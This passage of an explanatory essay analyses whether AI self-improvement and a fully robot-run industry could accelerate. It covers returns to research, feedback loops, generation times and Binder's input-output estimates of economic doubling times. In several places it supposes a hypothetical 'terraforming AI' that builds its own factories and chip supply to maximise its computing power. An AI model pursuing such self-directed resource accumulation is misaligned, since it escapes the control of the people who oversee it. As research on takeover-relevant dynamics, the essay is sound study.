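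The world total, in turn, has grown because companies have been spending more of their money on AI. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers had no more chips to take from others, spending would have to more than double every year for their computing power to keep growing fourfold a year. Spending that started at 1 percent of world output and doubled every year would exceed all of present output after seven years. Growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

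Progress in AI would continue after these shifts ended, because companies would keep adding chips for years even if spending stayed constant, and both chips and software could keep improving. But once AI's share of the economy stopped rising, spending on chips could grow only as fast as the economy. An economy growing 3 percent a year takes more than a century to grow 32-fold, while an automated industry that doubled every year would take five years.

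## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fade?

More chips let an AI do more research, but the research also gets harder, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Self-improvement speeds up if the AI's capacity for research grows faster than the difficulty, and fades if it doesn't. Von Neumann suspected a similar dividing line for machines that build machines. In a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, he described a "critical size" below which each machine builds something simpler than itself, and above which the process can become "explosive". He never defined that size precisely, but economists have a formula for the dividing line in AI research.

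### The growth condition

If AI does all the research at an AI developer, the amount of research it can do depends on the developer's hardware, *C*, and how efficiently the software uses that hardware, *S*. Doubling either one lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems that good need about as much computing power to run as today's do. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

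With a suitable choice of units, the growth rate of software efficiency is

(*S* × *C*)<sup>*a*</sup> ÷ *S*<sup>*b*</sup> = *S*<sup>*a*−*b*</sup> × *C*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *a* measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If *a* is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. Economists usually expect *a* to be below 1, because people (or AIs) working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The number *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, every doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces.

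The returns to research, *r* = *a*/*b*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the hardware is fixed, only *S* can change the growth rate. Each software improvement then makes the next one come sooner if *r* is above 1 and later if *r* is below 1, while growth is steady if *r* is exactly 1.

The table below covers ten doublings of software efficiency, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, with *b* set to 1. In the first three rows, the first doubling takes a year. The last row starts at the same speed as the first row but adds hardware.

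| Returns to research | Hardware | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Fixed | 1 year | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 1 | Fixed | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.3 | Fixed | 1 year | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 0.7 | Doubles every year | 10 months | 5.5 months | 5.7 years |

Software keeps improving even when self-improvement fades. At 0.7, it still improves a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, but this takes a generation. At 1.3, the formula implies that an unlimited number of further doublings follow within eight months of the tenth.

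### What growing hardware adds

The last row of the table is the one that matters most for an AI with its own factories. Suppose hardware grows at a steady rate *g*. The extra hardware pushes the growth rate of software up, while the increasing difficulty pulls it down, and the pull gets stronger as software grows faster. The two balance when software grows at

*r*/(1 − *r*) × *g*

With *r* at 0.7, software's long-run growth rate is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.3, times *g*. If robots doubled the AI's hardware every year, its software would settle at about 2.3 doublings a year, or one every five months. Effective compute, the product of hardware and software, would grow about tenfold a year. Growing industry can therefore sustain progress that software alone could not. If the factories stopped adding hardware, progress would start to fade again.

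This progress is fast but steady. It accelerates only if *g* rises, for example because a more capable AI builds chip factories more quickly. The multiplier is very sensitive to *r*. It is 1 when *r* is 0.5 and 9 when *r* is 0.9, so a modest error in measuring *r* leads to a large error in estimating how much software progress each new factory brings.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Tadepalli focused on how efficiently finished models run, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. The most direct estimate of this improvement, about 3.2-fold a year, comes from a small set of models over a short period, so Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of how quickly training had become more efficient. The combined estimate is about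 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading developers grew about 2.4-fold a year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates, by Eth and Davidson (2025), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), and Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
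| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

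The result also depends on what counts as research effort. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, growing faster than staff numbers. If research effort had tripled each year, Tadepalli's figure for efficiency would give an *r* of 0.84, and software progress on fixed hardware would fade.

A high *r* might not be enough, either. In Tadepalli's model, AI must also become able to do more kinds of research task, or the remaining ones will limit progress. On recent trends, this second condition looks easier to meet. It requires a value above 1, and the central estimate is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the data are too noisy. The share was zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains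 and 85 percent among the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of anything else in the model.

### Can research outrun a shortage of chips?

The growth formula assumes research requires only thinking, but AI researchers test most of their ideas by running experiments, which use chips. Tadepalli's model also leaves this out.

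The formula can be adjusted to include the computing that experiments need. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and on computing for experiments, and better software doesn't reduce the computing each experiment needs. Doubling *S* then raises research effort by only half a doubling, so *r* must exceed 2 for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. None of the central values in the table is that high. If nothing can substitute for experiments, progress on fixed hardware fades whatever *r* is. When hardware is growing, software then grows at *r* times the hardware growth rate. If hardware doubles every year, an *r* of 0.7 gives 0.7 software doublings a year instead of 2.3.

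The main statistical evidence is Whitfill and Wu's study of four leading developers. They found that researchers could replace experiments either easily or not at all, depending on how they measured computing. Chan and colleagues take this to mean that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The dispute is mainly about whether experiments do have to grow in that proportion.

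A shortage of chips might hold research back because small experiments could understate an idea's value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the biggest algorithmic advances saved more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. In that case, an AI with fixed hardware could keep discovering better algorithms without benefiting from them until it had more chips.

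There are several replies:

- **Small experiments can predict large ones.** Researchers already use the results of very small training runs to forecast how much larger ones will perform. Chan and colleagues think that further research could plausibly improve these forecasts.
- **Developers may find what they look for.** Companies whose chip stocks were growing fast had every reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. An AI with fixed hardware would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent, Cunningham and colleagues point out.
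- **A good researcher wastes fewer experiments.** When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025.

The last reply relies on a company's test of its own product, and choosing better experiments doesn't remove the need to run them. But neither side can be proved right without observing a leading developer work for years with a fixed stock of chips, and nobody has done that. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

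A terraforming AI could build more chips, but if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest models, it would have to increase its number of chips faster than the size of its models to end the shortage of chips for experiments.

### The feedback loops as a graph

Cunningham and colleagues offer a more general way to tell whether self-improvement will accelerate. They draw AI progress as a graph in which arrows connect each quantity to the quantities it affects. For example, one arrow runs from software efficiency to AI capability, and another runs from capability to the discovery of further software improvements. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity it points to when the quantity it starts from rises by 1 percent.

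A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.3 percent, the loop has a strength of 0.6. One weak arrow therefore weakens the whole loop. Efficiency also affects discovery directly, forming a second loop, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find. With hardware and human labour fixed, progress accelerates if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

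To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into three numbers whose product must exceed 1:

1. **The return to research.** Software efficiency and research effort had both been growing roughly threefold a year, which gives a value of 1. This is another estimate of *r*.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** On Epoch AI's capabilities index, each doubling of effective compute has added about 4.5 points.
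3. **The effect of capability on research effort.** Direct evidence is almost entirely lacking, so the authors worked out how large this effect would have to be.

For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent. The best recent estimate is about 9 percent. Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the estimate spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At 9 percent a point, doubling the software's efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the loop does not yet sustain itself.

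That conclusion is tentative. The fourfold figure comes from engineers judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. So even if the loop was too weak on average over the whole period, it could have been much closer to the threshold by the end.

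#### Narrow and broad capabilities

A loop can also accelerate without making the AI better at much else. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce things of economic value. The software loop needs only the narrow ones, so an AI's code could improve faster and faster without a similar acceleration in its factories. The AI could become extraordinarily good at making training runs efficient, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, where answers are also easy to check, but remain mediocre at managing a copper mine.

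Even narrow progress may come in spurts. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage a million times more efficient would not quite double the efficiency of the whole run. Other parts of the software are already close to their limits. Code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

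METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found a pattern of this kind when it asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. The agents' first improvements cost little, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent per run. Human contributors had put in about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent of extra speed. Cunningham, who works at METR, and colleagues take this as a sign that merely spending more on AI researchers currently adds little. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run.

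#### Loops through the economy

The calibration assumes fixed hardware, but a terraforming AI's hardware would not be fixed. More capable AI can raise output, and some of that output can be spent on chips and data that make the AI more capable still. The extended version of the graph adds the strengths of these economic loops to that of the software loop, and self-improvement speeds up only if the total exceeds 1. On the rough figures above, the software loop contributes about 0.6, so the economic loops would need to contribute more than about 0.4.

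Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much improvements in AI raise economic output. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. The survey is weak evidence about an economy in which AI could build chip factories by itself, since none of those firms had such an AI.

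Economic theory gives more support to the physical side of the loop than the survey does. Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. They conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise economic growth, while automating research alone might not. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* is consistent with this, giving chip technology a 65 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, between the figures for software and chip production.

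The loops can also make up for one another's weaknesses. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that fully automates software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. The paper describes the simulation as simple, and something would stop real growth before it became infinite, possibly the time each improvement takes to have an effect.

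### How long does one turn of the loop take?

The growth formula assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, developers must first train the new model, or builders must finish the new factory. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one full cycle of improvement the "generation time" and argues that it largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

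If the first turn takes a year and each later turn takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, infinitely many turns take 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 years in total. The first ten take about four and a half years, and all the rest fit into the following six months or so. If the AI gained a fixed amount of capability on every turn, its capability would pass every finite level within five years.

Ord proves that growth of this kind, which becomes infinite at a finite date, requires exactly two things:

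- **The Zeno condition:** The generation times must add up to a finite total. It is not enough for them to shrink towards zero. If the second turn takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total grows without limit, like the sum in NASA's calculation for its lunar seeds.
- **The boundlessness condition:** The gains must add up to more than any finite amount. They can get smaller from turn to turn, but not too quickly. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never add up to more than 2.

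Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If an AI's capability score were squared once a year, the score would go from 2 to 65,536 in four years, and its doubling time would shrink towards zero. But the score would be finite on any date, because the AI would have completed only a finite number of turns by then.

A minimum generation time therefore prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose the first turn of a loop that includes building a chip factory takes five years, and each later turn takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, but no factory can be finished in under two years. The loop reaches that minimum on the sixth turn and stays there. From then on, the AI's capability grows exponentially if each turn multiplies it by the same factor, or linearly if each turn adds the same amount.

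Ord considers such a minimum very likely. The loops that could improve AI take anywhere from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changed. Training a leading model can take three months or more. According to Chan and colleagues, developers might get around this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but it is unclear how far either approach can go.

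Ord finds it plausible that growth would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI takes over and the generation time falls, and then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time can fall no further. Growth would eventually level off as the AI approaches some limit on its capability. An observer in the accelerating phase could not tell how it would end. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 would look like a rise towards infinity, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth would be very fast but still finite. Measuring *r* over a limited period would not show how the acceleration ends either, because the returns could change later.

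Growth can be fast even with a long generation time. If a turn took two years but multiplied effective compute by ten, effective compute would double about every seven months. A long turn does limit how often the AI can use its latest improvements to build more hardware. With three-month software turns and two-year factories, the AI would complete eight rounds of software research before a new factory made its first chip. If *r* were below 1, each round would bring a smaller gain than the last until the chips arrived, and progress would then pick up. Finishing a factory every month would smooth out these surges, but each factory would still use designs from the AI of two years earlier, unless the builders could change the plans during construction.

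## How fast could a fully automated industry double?

In the long run, an AI's stock of chips can grow only as fast as the industry that makes and powers them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an economy run entirely by robots and AI could double in about 9 to 14 months. It would need no new technology beyond the robots and AI themselves, but it would have to reinvest all its output in growth.

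Binder calculated this from US government statistics on what each industry buys and owns. The method is easiest to follow for an imaginary economy with only one industry.

### One industry that builds itself

Suppose the industry makes $100 worth of machines a year and owns $200 worth. It uses up $40 of its output as inputs. A tenth of its machines wear out each year, so another $20 goes on replacing them. The remaining $40 expands the stock of machines by 20 percent. At that rate the industry doubles in about 3.5 years.

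This 20 percent is the industry's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. As a formula,

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*

where *a* is the share of output used up as inputs (0.4), *k* is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output (2), and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year (0.1). Wages do not appear because nobody works there.

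Robots could run the machines for three times as many hours. The same $200 of machinery would then produce $300 of goods a year and use up $120 of them as inputs. If machines age at the same pace however many hours they run, replacements still cost $20, which leaves $160 for growth. The growth rate rises to 80 percent, and the doubling time falls to about 10 months.

New machines can't start work the moment they are finished, though. If delivery and installation take half a year, the machines that start work today come from the smaller economy of six months ago. The faster the economy is growing, the smaller it was then, so the growth rate has to satisfy

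*g* × *e*<sup>*g*/2</sup> = 0.8

The solution is about 0.59, or a doubling every 1.2 years. At that rate, the economy of six months ago was about three-quarters of its present size, so it supplied about three-quarters as many new machines. (These are continuous growth rates. At 59 percent, the economy grows 1.8-fold over a year.)

### From one industry to 398

Real industries depend on one another. Suppose a machine works needs $1 of machines and 50 cents of steel for each dollar of yearly output. If steel were free and nothing wore out, the works could grow 100 percent a year. But if a steel mill needs $3 of machines for each dollar of yearly steel output, making that 50 cents of steel takes another $1.50 of machines. Each dollar of the works' yearly output then requires $2.50 of machines in total, and the growth rate falls to 40 percent. To keep growing at that rate, the economy must have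 60 percent of its machines in steel mills.

Input-output tables make this calculation possible for a whole country. They record what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. The US Census Bureau now collects the data every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis spends years turning them into tables. The newest detailed set therefore describes 2017, as Binder explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

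Binder arranged these data for 398 sectors in three matrices:

- *A* gives the dollars of each good that a sector uses up for each dollar of its output.
- *D* gives the dollars of each good it needs to replace worn-out capital.
- *B* gives the dollars of each good it must own, as equipment or buildings, for each dollar of yearly output.

If *x* lists the output of every sector, and every sector grows at the same rate *g*, output has to cover all three uses:

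*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The one-industry economy is the case in which *A* is 0.4, *D* is 0.2 and *B* is 2. With many sectors, this is an eigenvalue problem, so only certain growth rates have a matching mix of sectors. Only one of these rates has a mix with no negative outputs, according to the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about matrices. That rate is the economy's Von Neumann growth rate, and its mix is the one that can sustain it. To include delays, Binder multiplied each entry in *B* by *e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, where *T* is the delay for that good, and had a computer adjust *g* until the two sides matched.

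Von Neumann's own 1937 model also included prices. He proved that the economy has a steady growth rate equal to the interest rate, and that no line of production earns a return above that rate, as QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains. In an economy that doubled every year, the interest rate would be close to 70 percent, compounded continuously. Investors would be reluctant to pay for a factory that took years to build, or to pay extra for one that would last for decades.

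### The American figures

American businesses own about $27 trillion of equipment and buildings. Binder included another $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants that industry relies on, and added two new sectors to replace human workers, one for robots and one for data centres.

He priced a mass-produced humanoid robot at $30,000, because it contains much the same kinds of parts as a car. A robot that works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour produces about $260,000 of value a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Binder puts the price of current humanoids, which companies make in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering, in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

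The AI that controls the robots runs in data centres. Binder used a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that. It can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one server replaces about 130 workers. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000. At $70,000 a year per worker, it would pay for itself in about two and a half weeks, not the one week Binder gives.

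At these prices, the cost of replacing people barely slows growth. If factories ran day and night, making robots and computing free would shorten the doubling time by less than a month. With robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy would still double in about a year and a half. But Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so computing needs could be well over ten times Binder's central figure. At a hundred times that figure, the data centre capacity to replace one worker would cost about $330,000, or nearly five years of that worker's wages.

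The number of hours factories run makes more difference. Binder considered current hours and "emergency" hours, when plants run day and night, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. He also considered a theoretical maximum with no stops. He expects a robot economy to fall between the last two, because robots could change tools and do repairs faster than people, but machines would still have to cool down. The table gives doubling times in years, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

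| Assumption added | Current hours | Emergency hours | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and computing are free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing have a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The headline range of nine months to 1.2 years comes from the fourth row.

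In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1.1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction from 4.7 percent to almost 20 percent. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2 percent. Binder warns against taking these shares too literally, since prices would change a great deal.

#### Mining and energy

The third row allows for poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels. Poorer ores take only about 0.02 off a growth rate of 0.79, even though Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, and iron mines about one and a half times as much.

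Energy is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Binder also calculated growth rates for industry run entirely on electricity, using costs projected for 2030. Solar power with four hours of battery storage, which would not run a factory through the night, lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and nuclear power lowers it to 0.50. The doubled capital in the table lowers it only to 0.70. The 1.2-year figure therefore seems to describe an economy that still burns a good deal of fossil fuel. Binder's later article estimates that at today's costs, an all-electric economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

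#### Construction time

In the fourth row, new equipment waits an average of one month before it starts work, and buildings wait six months. Because materials arrive throughout construction, the average wait is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a one-year project. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

Even if building projects took four years, which corresponds to a two-year wait before buildings come into use, the economy would double in about 1.4 years. This assumes emergency hours, equipment that starts work at once, and no extra mining costs. The economy could double in less time than it takes to finish one building because it would start so many. By value, construction in progress would be about 1.7 times the buildings in use.

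#### Consumption

To estimate how much people would consume, Binder used the Ramsey model, a standard economic model of saving. In this model, the best growth rate is

(*g* − *ρ*)/*η*

where *g* is the maximum growth rate, *ρ* measures how impatient people are, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With no impatience, people would reinvest everything if *η* were 1 and half of everything if it were 2. Most estimates lie between those values, and the most common answer in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1. The assumptions behind the table's last row cut growth to between 50 and 60 percent of the maximum.

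Competition could push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 by reinvesting all their output, but one consumed half of its output, the other would be producing about twice as much as its rival after two years.

For a terraforming AI, most of its own thinking would count as consumption. The data centres in Binder's calculation only replace human labour in production, and the fastest-growing economy devotes about 0.5 percent of its output to them. Using chips to train a successor would leave the AI with less to reinvest. An AI that wanted as many chips as possible in ten years might therefore spend the first few years building steel mills.

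If the AI devoted a constant share of the industry's output to making its own chips, its stock of chips would grow at the same rate as the industry. With returns to research of 0.7, as in the earlier example, and chips doubling every 1.2 years, growth in effective compute would settle at about sevenfold a year. If chips doubled every 2.2 years, it would settle at about threefold. Both rates are slower than in recent years, but an automated industry could sustain them without devoting a rising share of its output to chips.

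### New recipes, and some old ones

All these figures assume that industry keeps the production methods of 2017, which people chose when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. Binder expects a robot economy to grow considerably faster once it can change those methods. In a later part of his series, he estimates that an economy using only methods that exist or once existed could grow at a maximum rate of 1 to 2 per year, doubling every four to eight months.

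Binder is most confident about removing things that industry needs only because it employs people, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Removing these and speeding up construction brings the doubling time to about nine and a half months. The faster construction is a strong assumption, because he removes all regulatory delay and has robots match the quickest building times on record.

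Three other changes are less certain:

- AI could run ordinary plants more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement errors.
- Builders could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. The machine does almost all its work when it is a negligible part of the economy, so it makes sense to build something flimsier and have more of it now.
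- Factories could use more robot workers and less specialised machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of the wages they replace, so many labour-saving machines would no longer be worth building.

All four changes together give a doubling time of about six and a half months.

Binder also calculated the Von Neumann growth rate for earlier American economies and found that it has more than halved since 1947. Output per worker rose greatly over that time, largely because industry replaced workers with machinery, but this also tied up more capital for each unit of output. When robots make labour cheap, the extra capital matters more than the saved labour. A 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could then be a better investment than a 2017 mill that needs five workers but much more machinery.

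To see how much the old methods might help, Binder had a computer choose the cheapest recipe for each of 97 goods from those used in the American economy in 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. With the first three changes added, the economy doubled in four and a half to five months. Doubling took about seven and a half months when he used only the goods he could compare most reliably, in units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, and the only other change was to remove what human workers need.

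Some of the machinery added since 1947 probably does more than save labour. It may make products more precise or factories less polluting, and an AI that went back to old methods would lose those benefits. Binder tried to leave out goods that had changed too much to compare, but he is less confident about the wider comparisons.

Delays also limit the gains from better recipes. Suppose better recipes doubled the one-industry economy's delay-free growth rate from 80 to 160 percent. With a half-year delay, growth would rise only from 59 to about 98 percent. Doubling the delay-free rate again, to 320 percent, would raise actual growth to about 150 percent. As growth gets faster, shortening construction becomes more useful than saving capital.

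### Two rougher estimates

Before Binder published his series, Davidson and Hadshar made two quick estimates in an appendix to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. Both estimates assume present-day physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

Their first estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital, according to the note. Both figures should almost certainly be in trillions, since American businesses own about $27 trillion of equipment and buildings altogether. The mistake does not affect the ratio, which implies that factories take about two years to produce their own value. (The note's summary also prints the formula for the doubling time upside down, but the calculation is the right way up.)

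Davidson and Hadshar then adjusted the two-year estimate. The time needed to build complex factories and the cost of robots would lengthen the doubling time, but automated plants could also run at night, which would roughly offset this. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a further factor of two to four, which brought their estimate to roughly a year or less. That factor is mostly judgement, and without it the estimate would stay at about two years.

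The two-year figure also differs somewhat from a doubling time. Factories that continuously reinvest their output would double in about 1.4 years if nothing wore out, and in about 1.8 years if a tenth of their capital wore out annually. The calculation leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories, which Binder's method includes. Power plants need a lot of capital for each dollar of output.

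The second estimate is based on a humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assumed that a robot would do six times as much, because it would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive as the average worker. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. The work of Binder's robot is worth nearly the same amount, and his estimate of six weeks is shorter mainly because his robot costs $30,000.

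Neither payback time is a doubling time for the economy, because a robot can earn back its price in six weeks only if the factory that makes robots already exists. Davidson and Hadshar note that today's price covers only a small part of that factory's cost, since its owner expects to use it for years. If the owner normally spreads the cost over ten years but the robots have to double in one, each robot must cover ten times as large a share. Building a factory in weeks would also cost far more than building it in a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raised their estimate to one to two years, then lowered it to about a year because AI would remove the cost of human engineers and managers.

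| Estimate | First result | After adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Value added by factories | About 2 years | About 1 year or less |
| Payback time of a humanoid robot | About 5 months | About 1 year or less |
| Binder, with 2017 methods | 6 to 14 months | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| Binder, with changed methods | Not applicable | 4 to 8 months |

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on the factory estimate. They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. Those industries were small, though, and could draw materials, machines and workers from the rest of the economy, which an industry that makes up most of the economy could not do. Elsewhere in the appendix, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably take a few years to double at first.

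The estimates of about a year are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the factory comparison. Arnscheidt also did much of the early work on Binder's project, and Davidson commented on Binder's drafts.

### How far to trust the method

In 1945, Leontief used input-output tables to forecast how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. But he was looking five years ahead in an economy that kept roughly the same mix of industries. In Binder's economy, machinery's share of output is 16 times what it is today. The calculation assumes that the last machine tool factory would need the same inputs per dollar as the first. Mass production might make the last one cheaper, but shortages could make it more expensive.

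Binder tested whether the result was specific to the United States by repeating the simplest version, with free labour and current hours, for 18 rich countries. He excluded Britain and Ireland because of problems with their data. Doubling times for the rest ranged from about 1 year in France and Finland to 1.8 years in Germany. The 18 countries did not include China, the world's largest manufacturer.

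Using fewer sectors changes the answer only modestly. The international tables have 45 sectors and give the United States a doubling time of 1.3 years, compared with 1.1 years from the detailed tables, which have 398. But the detailed calculation also relies on coarse capital data. The government reports how much capital industries own for only about 70 broad groups, so Binder had to assign each sector, such as chip manufacturing, its group's average capital per dollar of output.

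Averages can also hide a bottleneck. The tables treat the machines that print the most advanced chips like any other equipment, which the economy can produce more of by spending more. But only ASML makes these machines, using parts that few other firms can supply. Binder argues that chips are too small a share of the economy's capital to hold it back for long. That would be right if money could buy a faster expansion, but dollar figures don't show whether it could. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it assumes that the country would make the goods it now imports by the methods of its remaining domestic producers.

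The most important assumption is that the robots can do the work. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery, and that robot hardware is already good enough, since surgeons and submarine crews have worked through remote-controlled machines for decades. But people controlled those machines, and Binder himself says that current AI is not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. If robots needed ten times as many hours as people to do the same work, the ten-times-cost figures would be closer to the truth. If they couldn't do some essential jobs at all, the calculation wouldn't apply.

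The work is also recent and has not gone through peer review. Binder lowered his growth rates moderately in May 2026 after revising the costs of robots and computing. He says he wrote the appendices, which contain most of the technical detail, with heavy help from Anthropic's Claude. For the estimate with cheaper equipment, Claude also generated the figures for how far builders could cut back on each type of capital, and no measurements support them. These figures matter most for the four-to-eight-month range. The basic calculation uses public data and standard mathematics, so other researchers could check it.

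Even a perfect calculation of this kind would give only the maximum growth rate of an economy that is already fully automated and has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that a bigger initial investment would create that economy sooner but wouldn't make it grow faster in the long run. Vasco Grilo makes a more general criticism in a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but are of very little help in judging how likely it is.

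Binder's own argument leaves room for that view. He thinks economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen. He says they may be right, but that this is a claim about technology that input-output tables can't settle.

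## How long would it take to get there from today's economy?

Even if robots could do all its work, the US economy could not immediately start doubling every year, because it makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Machinery and construction would have to grow from about 6 percent of its output to more than a third. This shift would take time because machine tools, which are needed to make more machine tools, would be in short supply.

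### Growing from a small start
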